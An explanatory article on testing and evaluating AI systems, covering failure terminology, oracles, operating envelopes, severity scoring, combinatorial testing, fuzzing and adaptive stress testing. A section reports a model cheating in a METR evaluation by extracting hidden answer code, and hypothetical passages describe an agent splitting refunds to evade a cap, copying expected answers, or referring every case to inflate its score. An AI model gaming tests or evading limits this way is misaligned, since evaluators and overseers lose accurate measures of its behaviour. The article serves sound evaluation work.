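# Measuring anomalous behaviour, failure modes and fragility in AI test and evaluation

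## Anomalies, failures and failure modes

Test and evaluation means finding out how a system behaves and judging whether that behaviour is good enough for a particular use. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, describes testing as any activity that aims to detect differences between existing and required behaviour. Evaluators then judge the test results so that someone can decide, for instance, whether to release a product, buy it or send it back for repair.

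Several groups may test the same system. Developers test it while they build it, and independent evaluators, who have no stake in the sale, check the developers' claims. Buyers test before they accept delivery, and in defence the buyer's program office works alongside separate test agencies. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires those agencies to withhold a set of test data from the developers so that nobody can tune a model to it. Testers also depend on what developers tell them about the system. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of defence testing from a Washington think tank, calls for contracts to require disclosure of which parts of a system use AI, because testers may otherwise not know.

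In developmental testing, engineers measure what a system and its parts can do, and where they fail, while the design can still change. In operational testing, the intended users work with the whole system under realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it serves its purpose.

Much of this work tries to establish what happened in single events where something went wrong or looked odd. The rest concerns performance under stressors, which are conditions that can reduce performance, such as fog or a software tool timing out. Robustness is how well performance holds up under a stated set of stressors. Resilience is how far and how fast acceptable performance returns after a loss. Zhang and colleagues use the word "resilience" in explaining robustness. Fragility is how sharply losses accelerate as a stressor grows.

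### Two running examples

Two invented examples make the terms concrete, and every figure attached to them is illustrative.

A camera on a warehouse vehicle sends pictures to an image detector, a model trained on photographs in which annotators had drawn a box around every person. For each picture, the detector computes candidate boxes, gives each a score between 0 and 1, drops those below 0.5 and returns the rest as a list. Braking software slows the vehicle when a box on the list lies in its path.

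The other example is a customer-service agent for an online shop. A language model reads the customer's message and can use software tools to look up an order, pay a refund and send a reply. The shop allows it to refund purchases of up to $200 within 30 days of delivery. Anything else goes to a member of staff.

The detector is a component, a part that testers can examine alone by feeding it stored pictures and comparing its lists with the annotators' boxes. The vehicle, with its camera, detector, braking software and brakes, is a system. The line between component and system is partly a choice. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), written to record a minimum shared vocabulary for engineers of many specialties, treats every component as a system, down to the level where further structure can't be seen or isn't of interest.

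So testers have to record the exact version and configuration they tested, which is called the system under test. For the refund agent, this includes the model, its standing instructions, its tools and the software around them. If the shop rewords the standing instructions, it has a different system under test, and earlier results may not carry over.

In *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) found a good deal of research on testing models alone but little on what happens once a model is built into a larger system and put to use. The Department of Defense manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and leaves out generative AI until test procedures for it mature. The manual therefore covers the camera component but not the refund agent, although the terms that follow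 apply to both.

### From fault to failure

Suppose the detector's training photographs show thousands of people standing and walking but almost nobody crouching. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a fault, the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. The fault lies dormant for months because everyone who crosses the vehicle's path is upright. Then a worker kneels in the aisle to read a label on a low pallet. His image activates the fault, and the detector computes a score of 0.31 for the box around him.

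That score is an error, meaning a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. At this point nothing has gone wrong outside the detector. A score of 0.52 would still be poor for a person in plain view, but the box would have passed the cut-off and nobody would have noticed. At 0.31, the detector drops the box and returns an empty list. The component has now failed because the error has reached its output.

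The chain begins again at the level of the vehicle, because Avižienis and colleagues treat one component's failure as an external fault for whatever relies on it. The empty list produces a new error in the braking software, whose state now records a clear path. If the vehicle also has a laser scanner that stops it short of any obstacle, the error may go no further, in which case the system has not failed even though one of its components has. Without the scanner, the vehicle drives on at full speed and breaks the requirement to slow down for people, which is a system failure. The effect is whatever follows from that failure, such as a near miss or a broken leg.

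A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system fails, described separately from its cause and effect. "Returns no box for a crouching person in plain view" is a failure mode. The team's best guess at its cause is the gap in the training photographs, but a badly angled camera could produce the same misses. If the camera were the cause, a team that had filed the incident under "training data gap" would collect more photographs without fixing the problem. The effect can vary too. If the system also has a laser scanner that detects the person, the same failure mode may result in only a log entry.

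Avižienis and colleagues characterise failure modes by what is wrong with the result, whether the failure comes with a warning, and its consequences for the surroundings. A result may have the wrong content, such as an empty list, or the wrong timing, such as a correct box that arrives after the vehicle has passed. The detector's miss comes without a warning. In test records, it is better to store consequences in a separate field, because adding a scanner can change them even when the detector stays the same.

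Avižienis and colleagues note that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to come from several faults present at once, so speaking of "the" cause is often a simplification. For example, the refund agent might call the payment tool, which pays the customer but times out before confirming. If the agent then calls the tool again, the customer receives two refunds. One fault is that the tool accepts the same request twice, and another is that the agent's standing instructions don't cover timeouts. Fixing either might have prevented the second refund.

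The double refund also shows why "failure" is hard to define. For a tester, a failure is an outcome or action that breaks the stated requirements. If the shop never wrote down that the agent must refund an order only once, the second payment is not a failure under this definition. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, regardless of what the specification says, so they would count the second payment as a failure and attribute it to a fault in the specification. They acknowledge that, under this wider definition, people may recognise a failure only by its consequences, and may dispute it even then. The tester's narrower definition makes counts more repeatable, but it requires another term for behaviour that looks wrong and breaks no written rule.

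### Anomalies

The companion term, "anomaly", means any observed behaviour that departs from a stated or reasonable expectation, whether or not it proves to be a failure. In its standard for classifying software anomalies, the engineering body IEEE (2010) allows the word to cover any "abnormality, irregularity, inconsistency, or variance from expectations". The 1993 edition had treated it as a synonym for error, fault, failure, bug and half a dozen other words. By 2010, IEEE considered the term too broad for precise communication and based its classification on narrower ones. IEEE now lists the standard as inactive, but the broad sense remains useful in testing AI because testers often cannot tell which narrower word applies when they observe a behaviour.

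IEEE and Avižienis and colleagues define "error" differently. IEEE defines an error as a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault as the manifestation of that error in the software. Avižienis and colleagues define an error as an incorrect internal state produced by a fault. A test record that mixes the two vocabularies will therefore use "error" for both the cause of a fault and its effect.

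An anomaly need not be a failure. Suppose the refund agent looks up the same order six times, then pays the right sum to the right customer. The testers expected one look-up, but no requirement limits the number and the customer is satisfied, so nothing has failed. The behaviour is still worth recording because it may be a symptom of an error that happened to do no harm this time. For example, the model may handle the format of the order record badly, and might refund the wrong item if the record contained two. The repeated look-ups may also mean nothing, but the tester cannot know without investigating further.

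The opposite case, a failure that looks normal, is easier to overlook. In every release test, the detector misses 8 of 100 people standing at the far end of a dim aisle. Each miss is a failure because it breaks the requirement to report people within range. The engineers have come to expect this figure. The output looks normal too, because the detector returns an empty list for every picture of bare floor, and most pictures are of bare floor. Strictly speaking, each miss is also an anomaly, since a requirement is a stated expectation, but a monitoring program that flags unusual outputs would pass over all eight. Finding them requires comparing the list with a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a behaviour is acceptable. Here the oracle is an annotator's record of who stood in the aisle. A team therefore has to check requirements to find its most common failures, and also look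 for unusual outputs if it is to investigate cases like the six look-ups.

### Why learned components are harder to test

The shop could write its 30-day limit as a line of code. A tester who reads that line knows that behaviour changes between day 30 and day 31, and after testing both days has good grounds for trusting the code on earlier and later ones. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls hand-written AI of this kind "just software", to which standard test methods apply.

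Developers build a learned component by running a procedure that adjusts numerical parameters until the outputs fit the training examples. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of these parameters, and they generally have no plain meaning in terms of the task, so nobody can open a detector and find the part that makes it miss kneeling people. As a result, testers do not know where to probe. Aircraft testers know from physics to expect abrupt changes near the speed of sound. For most machine learning, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, no theory predicts where the equivalent places lie, and poor performance can occur in scattered places across the whole range of conditions instead of clustering at the edges. The usual experimental designs test spaced points and fill in the values between them on the assumption that behaviour changes smoothly, so they tend to overestimate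 how predictable learned components are.

The specification is also partial, and careful drafting cannot make it complete. Developers train a detector because nobody can define what a person looks like in terms of pixels. The requirement "Report every person within ten metres" is sensible, but it does not specify how to treat a mannequin or a reflection in a steel door. Zhang and colleagues report that people usually have to confirm correct answers by hand, and that false alarms are common among reported machine-learning bugs because reliable oracles are hard to obtain. Some anomalies will therefore turn out to be mistakes in the tester's expectation.

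Chandrasekaran and colleagues count differing results from identical inputs among the general traits of machine-learning systems, though this fits the refund agent better than the camera. A language model usually picks each successive word by a weighted random draw, so the same complaint, sent twice, may bring a refund one time and a referral to staff the next. A trained detector normally returns the same boxes when it receives exactly the same pixels. But testers on a warehouse floor can never recreate a scene down to the pixel, and some models are brittle, meaning that a very small change in input causes a large change in output. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most faults remaining in large conventional programs are also elusive, meaning that testers struggle to reproduce what triggers them.

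Finally, behaviour depends on training data, which changes how testers find faults. In conventional software they look in the code. In machine learning, according to Zhang and colleagues, the fault may also lie in the data or in the framework, the library of ready-made routines on which the training code runs. Nobody can identify the fault by inspecting the model's parameters. The team may suspect that the detector misses kneeling workers because its training photographs include too few crouching people, but this remains a hypothesis until they add such photographs, retrain and repeat the test. Even if the new model passes, it may have changed in ways that no one thought to check. The added photographs also might not be the reason it passed, since the Department of Defense manual warns that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. To find out, the team would also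 have to retrain on the old photographs more than once and see whether the misses return.

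## Stating expected behaviour and what counts as failure

Before testers can count a detector's misses or an agent's wrong payments, they need a way to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. For a payroll program, an accountant can work out a few payslips by hand and compare them with the output. This is rarely possible for learned components because, as Zhang and colleagues put it, developers build them to answer questions for which no previous answer exists. A warehouse, for example, uses a detector because it doesn't already know where people will be standing in each new picture. Software engineers call this lack of known answers the oracle problem. Testers work around it with partial oracles, and each kind misses a different kind of error.

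### Labelled answers

The most direct oracle is an answer that a person wrote down beforehand. For the camera component, the answers are the boxes that annotators drew. The detector's boxes almost never match these exactly, so the tester also needs a matching rule. A common rule is to divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and count the person as found if the ratio is at least 0.5.

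Suppose an annotator draws a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector's box covers only the top 80 rows of it (the figures in both running examples are illustrative). The boxes share 8,000 pixels out of 20,000, so the ratio is 0.4, which is below the cut-off, and the tester records a miss. But the braking software would have slowed the vehicle for that box. With a cut-off of 0.3, the tester would record a detection for the same picture, label and detector.

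Labels cover only the pictures that someone has annotated, and some labels are wrong. Labels also suit single outputs better than sequences of actions. The Department of Defense guidebook contrasts supervised learning, where each input has a known correct output, with reinforcement learning, where a model must make a series of choices to reach a goal. The refund agent also makes a series of choices, and whether an extra look-up was right may depend on what the agent did next. A tester can still label the end state, for example "order 1182 refunded once, for $40, nothing else changed", and compare it with the shop's database after the run.

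### Metamorphic relations

A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still know how two answers should relate. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the sine function. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), a program has a bug if its results for x and π − x differ by more than rounding error. A known link between a change in the input and a change in the output is called a metamorphic relation. In the driving research they survey, one such relation is that a car's steering angle should stay about the same when testers alter the weather in the picture. Another team checked whether a system classified similar images consistently, and 94% of the errors this check flagged in unlabelled data were real.

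If a picture is mirrored left to right, the boxes the camera component draws should be mirrored too. For the agent, a customer who writes "I'd like my money back" should get the same refund as one who writes "please refund me". The agent's language model draws its words at random, so a different result for one pair of messages is weak evidence of a failure. The tester has to run each wording many times, say 50, and compare how often the agent gives the refund.

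A metamorphic relation compares outputs with each other, not with the correct answer, so consistent errors pass. A program that returns zero for every input satisfies the sine relation, and a detector that misses a kneeling worker in both a picture and its mirror image passes the mirror-image test.

The tester may also have the relation wrong. Suppose a tester assumes that a refund depends only on the time between delivery and complaint, and so moves both dates forward by one month and expects the same decision. If an order arrives on 15 February and the customer complains on 15 March, 28 days have passed (29 in a leap year), which is within the shop's limit of 30. A month later, the dates are 15 March and 15 April, 31 days apart, and the agent should refer the customer to staff. A correct agent would fail this test, and an agent that paid both times would pass it while breaking the shop's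 policy. Moving both dates by the same number of days avoids this error.

Similarly, the camera system need not detect the same people after a tester shrinks the picture to half size and fills the border with grey, even though the people seem unchanged. With a fixed lens, a person's height in the picture falls in proportion to distance, so a worker 6 metres away now looks like one at 12 metres, and the requirement covers only people within 10 metres. A missing box around that worker would not break the requirement. Zhang and colleagues report a comparable problem with simple classifiers, where relations that had to hold for two methods separately did not have to hold once researchers combined the methods. Testers therefore need to check each relation against the written requirements and try it on a few cases whose answers they know.

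### Differential testing

In differential testing, the tester feeds the same input to two or more similar systems and investigates any differences in their outputs. If two programs should implement the same algorithm but disagree, at least one has a defect. Zhang and colleagues report that differential testing of seven implementations of naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, found 16 faults. Disagreements need investigation before they can be counted as bugs. A tool that compared three deep-learning libraries found 104 distinct inconsistencies but only 12 bugs. Two detectors trained on different photographs are less alike than two implementations of one algorithm, and may disagree about a mannequin without either breaking a requirement.

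Comparing systems does not reveal errors that they share. If two detectors are trained on the same photographs, and almost nobody in those photographs is crouching, both will probably miss a kneeling worker. Both then return an empty list, so the tester sees no disagreement. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together.

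Suppose a tester compares two refund agents, each of which pays wrongly in 5% of 10,000 test cases. If their errors were independent, both would err in about 0.05 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 25 cases. If they fail on the same cases, the number could approach 500, and wherever both make the same wrong payment, the comparison won't reveal the error. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of correctness unless the tester has reason to think the systems err independently.

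### Rules and judges

Testers can identify some suspect behaviour without knowing the right answer. Zhang and colleagues describe two rules for checking car detection in video, one that flags a bounding box that flickers from frame to frame and one that flags a box containing other boxes. The second rule would raise false alarms in the warehouse, where the box around a nearby worker may correctly contain the box around someone further away.

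For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest an operating procedure like one a junior human operator would get. It lists permitted tools and targets, prohibited actions, when to stop or ask for help, and which actions need a person's confirmation. They want separate software to enforce these limits so that the agent cannot waive them. A tester can also automatically check each run record (the log of a test run's inputs, outputs, tool calls and changes to stored data) against the same rules.

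Rules catch only the failures their writers foresaw. If the shop caps each payment at $200, an agent can refund a $300 purchase as two payments of $150 and pass every check on payment size. An agent that never refunds anyone breaks no prohibition.

It is hard to write a rule for whether a reply misled the customer, so testers use a judge, a person or a model that reads outputs or run records and labels them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own staff judge the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People are slow and expensive judges, and models make errors of their own. Pan and colleagues warn that rankings of agents, and decisions to deploy them, can change with the judge. A report of a failure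 rate should therefore identify the judge, including the version if it is a model, and give the judge's instructions.

### Envelope and failure definition

An oracle classifies one behaviour at a time. Pan and colleagues require any claim about a system's reliability to include a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. Their operating envelope is the stated range of users, inputs, environments and tools for which the owners intend the system to work, plus the changes and attacks the owners expect. The evidence combines tests before release with monitoring afterwards, and it remains valid only while those conditions stay materially the same.

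A failure rate means little without a stated envelope. Suppose the detector misses 9 of 900 people in bright aisles and 8 of 100 at the far end of a dim one, for an overall rate of 1.7%. If the team drops dim aisles from the envelope, the rate falls to 1.0% even though the detector is no better. A team that redraws the envelope after seeing the results is therefore choosing its own failure rate. Dropping dim aisles is legitimate if the vehicle never enters them, but then something has to keep it out.

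Testers may also test a system outside its envelope. The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to account for conditions that may push a system outside its expected bounds, and defines negative testing as the deliberate use of invalid or unexpected inputs. Testers should report results from outside the envelope separately, because a miss in total darkness, for example, may not violate any requirement. They also need requirements that they can test in practice. They can test a requirement such as "within 10 metres" only if somebody measured the distances when taking the pictures.

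A definition of failure can miss dangerous behaviour. In a worked example, Pan and colleagues analyse reports from companies that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads between 2017 and 2019. In their analysis, a failure is a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode. As they acknowledge, this count misses hazardous driving when nobody takes over. For example, it would not include a car running a red light if the safety driver did not intervene.

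For agents, a definition of failure that covers only outcomes misses a great deal. Pan and colleagues also count unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. The refund agent therefore fails if it opens a stranger's order while searching for the right one, even if it then pays the correct sum.

They also count a correct answer that follows invalid reasoning as a failure. This is harder to apply because, as they point out, a language model can write out steps that did not produce its answer. A tester who fails a run for bad written reasoning may be grading an explanation made up after the decision. For the refund agent, it seems safer to define process failures by the actions in the run record and to log faulty reasoning as an anomaly.

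### Abstaining and severity

Pan and colleagues consider an agent reliable when it finds its information incomplete and hands the case to a person, and testers should count that as a success. But if they count every referral as a success, an agent that refers everything can outscore one that does useful work. Suppose an agent should settle 70 of 100 requests and refer the other 30. One agent settles 66 of the 70 correctly, mishandles 4 and refers the remaining 30, for a score of 96. A second agent refers all 100 and scores 100 if every referral counts, but only 30 if referrals count only when the case belongs with staff. Testers also need a separate count of unnecessary referrals, since each one takes staff time even though it does little harm.

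The detector cannot abstain, because the braking software treats an empty list as a clear path and the detector has no other way to signal that a picture is unusable. Its engineers could add a "picture unusable" signal that slows the vehicle, and the specification would then need a rule for scoring it.

Severity, meaning how bad the consequence of a failure is, also needs a scale before the first run, when nobody yet has a bad result to grade down. Pan and colleagues give a simple measure of risk:

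R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Risk is how often violations occur multiplied by their average severity. If one version of the refund agent makes 40 wrong payments in 1,000 runs, each costing the shop $5, its risk is 0.04 × $5, or $0.20 a run. Another version makes only 4 wrong payments in 1,000 runs, but one costs $2,000 and the others $5 each, an average of about $504. Its risk is 0.004 × $504, or about $2 a run, which is about ten times the first version's risk even though it fails a tenth as often.

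The second figure depends on a single payment, which might not recur in another thousand runs. Pan and colleagues describe this pattern of mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones as common in agents. Testers should therefore report the number of failures in each severity class as well as the average. They also cannot put class numbers into the formula, because class 3 is not three times as bad as class 1 in any agreed sense.

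### The two specifications

The table gives a short specification for each running example, with illustrative limits and classes. The camera's severity classes assume a vehicle without a laser scanner.

| | Camera component | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Return a box for every person within 10 metres | Refund eligible purchases once and in full; refer the rest to staff |
| System under test | Detector version and its 0.5 score cut-off | Model version, standing instructions, tools and surrounding software |
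| Operating envelope | Lit indoor aisles, including dim ones; clean lens; adults standing, walking or crouching | Customers writing in English about their own orders, including some who lie about dates; tools that sometimes time out |
| Wrong outcome | No matching box for a person who is at least half visible, or a box that arrives too late for braking | Wrong sum, wrong recipient, second payment, or refusal of an eligible customer |
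| Unacceptable process | None defined, since the component takes no actions | Opening another customer's order; splitting a payment to avoid the $200 limit |
| Abstaining | Not available | Success if the purchase cost over $200, arrived more than 30 days ago or lacks key facts; otherwise an unnecessary referral |
| Oracles | Annotators' boxes, with a matching ratio of 0.3; mirror relation for unlabelled pictures | Labelled end state; rules applied to run records; human judge for replies |
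| Minor severity | Missed person outside the vehicle's path | Loss under $50 |
| Serious severity | Missed person in the path, beyond stopping distance | Loss of $50 to $200, or refusal of an eligible customer |
| Critical severity | Missed person in the path, within stopping distance | Loss above $200, or exposure of another customer's data |

The matching ratio is 0.3 because the vehicle only needs to slow down, and a box around someone's head and chest is enough for that. A team measuring people's height from the same boxes would need a stricter rule.

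### How scoring rules change a result

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. It measured the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

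METR then worked out the time horizon under three ways of counting the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the largest estimate is more than 20 times the smallest. The choice of how to score cheating also affects which model looks stronger. The Decoder reports an estimate of 16 hours or more for an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That is above the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard method, but far below it if cheating counts as success.

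METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval runs to 11,400 hours. Estimates at the upper end were already fragile because only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder notes. The standard method's figure of 11.3 hours could be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. That method also counted any cheating METR failed to detect as a success. METR adds that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats.

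NIST, the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule. It is concerned that such a result may not measure what the evaluator thinks it does, and that counting it as a success penalises models that keep to the spirit of the task. This definition covers exploits that nobody foresaw, but someone must then decide what the evaluator intended after seeing the run. The refund agent's testers would face this decision if the agent found their file of expected payments in the test database and copied the answers. They can limit their discretion by deciding beforehand how to treat such cases, and by also publishing the result under the alternative treatments.

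Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer. Having more long tasks should make estimates at the upper end more stable, but testers will still have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheats.

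## Searching for conditions that cause failure

Once a team has defined the operating envelope and what counts as failure, it must then decide which cases to run. The detector could receive any picture taken in the aisles, and the refund agent any message a customer can write. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these inputs, and how they choose them limits what they can conclude.

### Sampling from expected use

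The obvious first step is to test a system on the kinds of cases it will meet in use, in the same proportions. For the refund agent, the shop could draw 1,000 requests at random from last year's messages and set up a test order for each. If the agent mishandles 12 of them, its failure rate in similar use is about 1.2%. Figures for the running examples are illustrative.

Random samples usually miss rare conditions. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 requests, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a sample of 10,000 still has a 37% chance. A shop that handles 10,000 requests a week would see that failure about once a week. Old messages are also an imperfect guide to new ones, since customers wrote them to human staff and may try things on a machine that they would not try on a person.

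Simulation allows much larger samples than a team could collect by photographing real people in a real aisle. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) examines ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It cites studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that ran one prototype through almost 6 million simulated encounters. About 1.7 in every 10,000 ended in a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

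### Gaps between test points

Testers use designed experiments to learn more from fewer runs. They fit a curve to results from a few spaced conditions, but the curve can mislead if performance changes abruptly between those conditions.

Say the detector misses 1% of people at 2 metres, 1% at 4, 2% at 6, 3% at 8 and 5% at 10. A smooth curve through these results predicts a miss rate of about 1.5% at 5 metres. That would be a reasonable guess for a physical sensor, but a learned detector might miss 30% of people at 5 metres with no sign of it in the five measurements. The margin of error wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the method estimates it from the scatter at the tested points. If that scatter is small, the margin at 5 metres will also be narrow and, as the Department of Defense guidebook warns, the worst cases can go unnoticed.

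Testing at every metre would expose this particular gap. However, ten factors with five values each have 9,765,625 combinations, so testing a finer grid soon becomes impossible.

The guidebook argues from how the methods work and does not measure how often learned components have such gaps. A team can check its own detector by running some extra tests at random distances and comparing the results with the curve. If the results match the curve, it is probably good enough for average performance. For worst cases, the guidebook recommends separate tests run in sequence, using each result to help choose the next.

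### Combinatorial coverage

Some failures occur only when two conditions are present at once. The detector may find standing people in dim light and crouching people in good light, yet miss a crouching person in dim light. Combinatorial testing is designed to include every combination of a chosen number of conditions at least once.

Ten factors with two values each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations. They form only 45 pairs, each with four possible pairs of values, so there are 180 value pairs to cover. Each test covers 45 of these, and six well-chosen tests cover all 180. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022), part of the documentation for a mathematics program, gives a construction that goes back to two papers from 1973. This construction could produce these six tests for the camera component.

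| Factor | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | bright | dim | dim | dim | bright | bright |
| Posture | upright | crouching | crouching | upright | crouching | upright |
| Distance | near | far | far | near | near | far |
| Floor | dry | wet | dry | wet | wet | dry |
| Clothing | pale | dark | pale | dark | pale | dark |
| Shelves | full | empty | full | full | empty | empty |
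| Vehicle | still | still | moving | moving | moving | still |
| Person faces | camera | camera | away | away | camera | away |
| Hands | empty | empty | carrying | empty | carrying | carrying |
| People | one | one | one | two | two | two |

In test 1, every factor takes its first value. Each factor then takes its second value in exactly three of the other five tests, and no two factors share the same three. Light and posture illustrate why this covers every pair of values. Test 1 has bright light with an upright person. The two factors take their second values in different sets of three tests, so at least one test has dim light with an upright person (test 4) and at least one has bright light with a crouching person (test 5). Two sets of three tests chosen from five must overlap, so at least one test has dim light with a crouching person (tests 2 and 3). The same reasoning applies to any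 two factors. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five, so the construction handles at most ten factors.

A test set with pairwise coverage can still miss a failure that needs three conditions. In the table, both tests that combine dim light with crouching put the person far away. A detector that misses only people who crouch near the vehicle in dim light would therefore pass all six tests, even though this is probably the most dangerous case. Ten two-valued factors have 960 combinations of three values, and six tests can cover at most 720 of them. LogiGear Magazine shows an array that covers all 960 in 13 tests, though it may still miss combinations of four values.

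The tests can also miss intermittent failures. If the detector misses 20% of crouching people in dim light, it has a 64% chance of passing both tests that contain the pair. When a test fails, the cause could be any of its 45 value pairs or something else, so the tester needs further runs to find it.

The tests can miss failures that occur between the chosen values. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that testers must first divide a continuous factor such as distance into a finite set of values. If "near" means 3 metres and "far" means 9, the tests do not show what happens at 5 metres. The guidebook accordingly lists covering arrays, as engineers call such sets of tests, among the techniques that may not be enough for learned components. Covering arrays also omit any factor that nobody thought to list.

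*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites empirical studies of conventional software in which tests of two- to four-way combinations of inputs could find more than 90% of failures. This figure may not apply to a detector, which runs much the same calculation on every picture, whereas interactions between inputs in conventional software affect the path through the code (NIST, 2016).

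The pass rate on a covering array also doesn't measure how good a detector is. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) compared an object detector's results on two-, three- and four-way test sets with the developer's own quality criteria, and the test sets did not reproduce those criteria. The experiment used a single detector and a rudimentary list of object classes, but the result isn't surprising, because a covering array only has to include each combination once, however common or rare that combination is in use.

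### Fuzzing and optimisation

In fuzzing, a program generates large numbers of random inputs, runs the system on each and records those that break a rule. For the refund agent, it could fill order records with random dates and quantities, make the payment tool time out at random moments, and check the database for second payments after every run. Fuzzing doesn't favour ordinary inputs over odd ones, so it reaches conditions that a sample of past requests would rarely include. It can also test a combination of five or six factors that no small covering array is guaranteed to include.

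Fuzzing needs an automated test oracle, since nobody can read 100,000 run records. Many of its inputs are also useless. Random pixels don't form a picture of an aisle, so a tester would normally start from real photographs and alter them at random. Fuzzers for conventional software often keep any input that reaches new code and then alter it further. This helps little with a detector, because almost every picture reaches all the code.

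Optimisation towards failure, which engineers also call falsification, uses a number that measures how close each test came to failing. This can be the detector's score for the person, since a score below 0.5 is a miss. A search might start with a computer-generated scene in which a crouching worker scores 0.74. The search program dims the light slightly and runs the detector again. If the score falls to 0.70, it keeps the change. If the score rises, it undoes the change and tries another, such as turning the worker a few degrees. After 60 runs the score may have dropped to 0.48, which gives the tester a scene in which the detector misses the worker.

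The program needs limits, or it will cause failures just by turning off the lights. If every scene stays inside the operating envelope, the failures it finds are ones the team has promised to prevent. If the tester further restricts the program to tiny changes, the size of the smallest change that causes a miss can also be used to measure robustness.

If the tester can see only the final boxes and not their scores, every detected person looks equally safe, and the program has no basis for choosing its next change to the scene. The tester then needs another measure, such as how far from the person the vehicle stopped in simulation. Even with a good measure, the program can get stuck on a scene where every small change raises the score, although a very different scene would be much worse. A search that finds no failure therefore doesn't prove that none exists. Lee and colleagues contrast this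 with formal verification, which can prove that a property holds throughout a mathematical model but is hard to apply to large, complex systems.

Testers can combine these methods. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* presents Sim-ATAV, a tool for driving systems that uses a covering array for factors with a few fixed values and optimisation for continuous ones. In the warehouse, testers would use the array to set posture and clothing, then the optimiser to adjust the light and distance.

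### Adaptive stress testing

An optimiser often finds failures that are real but hardly worth fixing. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No collision-avoidance software could prevent that crash, but a search that rewards only crashes will keep finding it. They therefore developed adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

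The method needs a simulator with a probability model of disturbances, meaning anything random that affects the environment, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles. At each time step t, the simulator is in a state s_t and a disturbance x_t occurs with probability p(x_t | s_t). (For continuous quantities such as wind speed, p is a probability density.) The aim is to find the run that makes

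p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1})

as large as possible, provided that the run ends in failure at time T.

Lee and colleagues treat this as a game for a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error to collect reward. The program plays against the system under test and chooses the disturbances. It receives:

- log p(x_t | s_t) at every step before the end
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
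- −d if the run ends without failure, where d is how far the run was from failing

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most likely failing run. The bonus for failure must be large enough that every failing run scores higher than every safe one.

In a warehouse simulator, one failing run might need a worker to step into the aisle (probability 0.05) just as a lamp flickers (0.02). Another might need a worker to sprint straight at the vehicle (0.00001). With everything else equal, the first has a log probability of ln(0.001) ≈ −6.9 and the second about −11.5. Both earn the bonus, so the program gets more reward for finding the first. The penalty d matters before the program has found any failure. A run in which the vehicle stops half a metre from someone loses less reward than one in which nobody comes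 near, and this steers the program towards dangerous situations.

The testers received ACAS X as compiled software and did not need access to its hidden internal state. Their program chose the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator, and each seed determined the next disturbance. The program returned more often to sequences of seeds that had earned high rewards, but it also favoured those it had tried less. Replaying a sequence that led to a failure reproduces the failure exactly, which makes it much easier to investigate.

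Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 search iterations on each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near collisions in 18 of them. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. When a search found no near collision, they could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed one.

The search found near collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Some came from a flaw in how the aircraft coordinated. They exchanged messages in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and then flew at the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, but the result shows that the method can find failures that engineers consider important.

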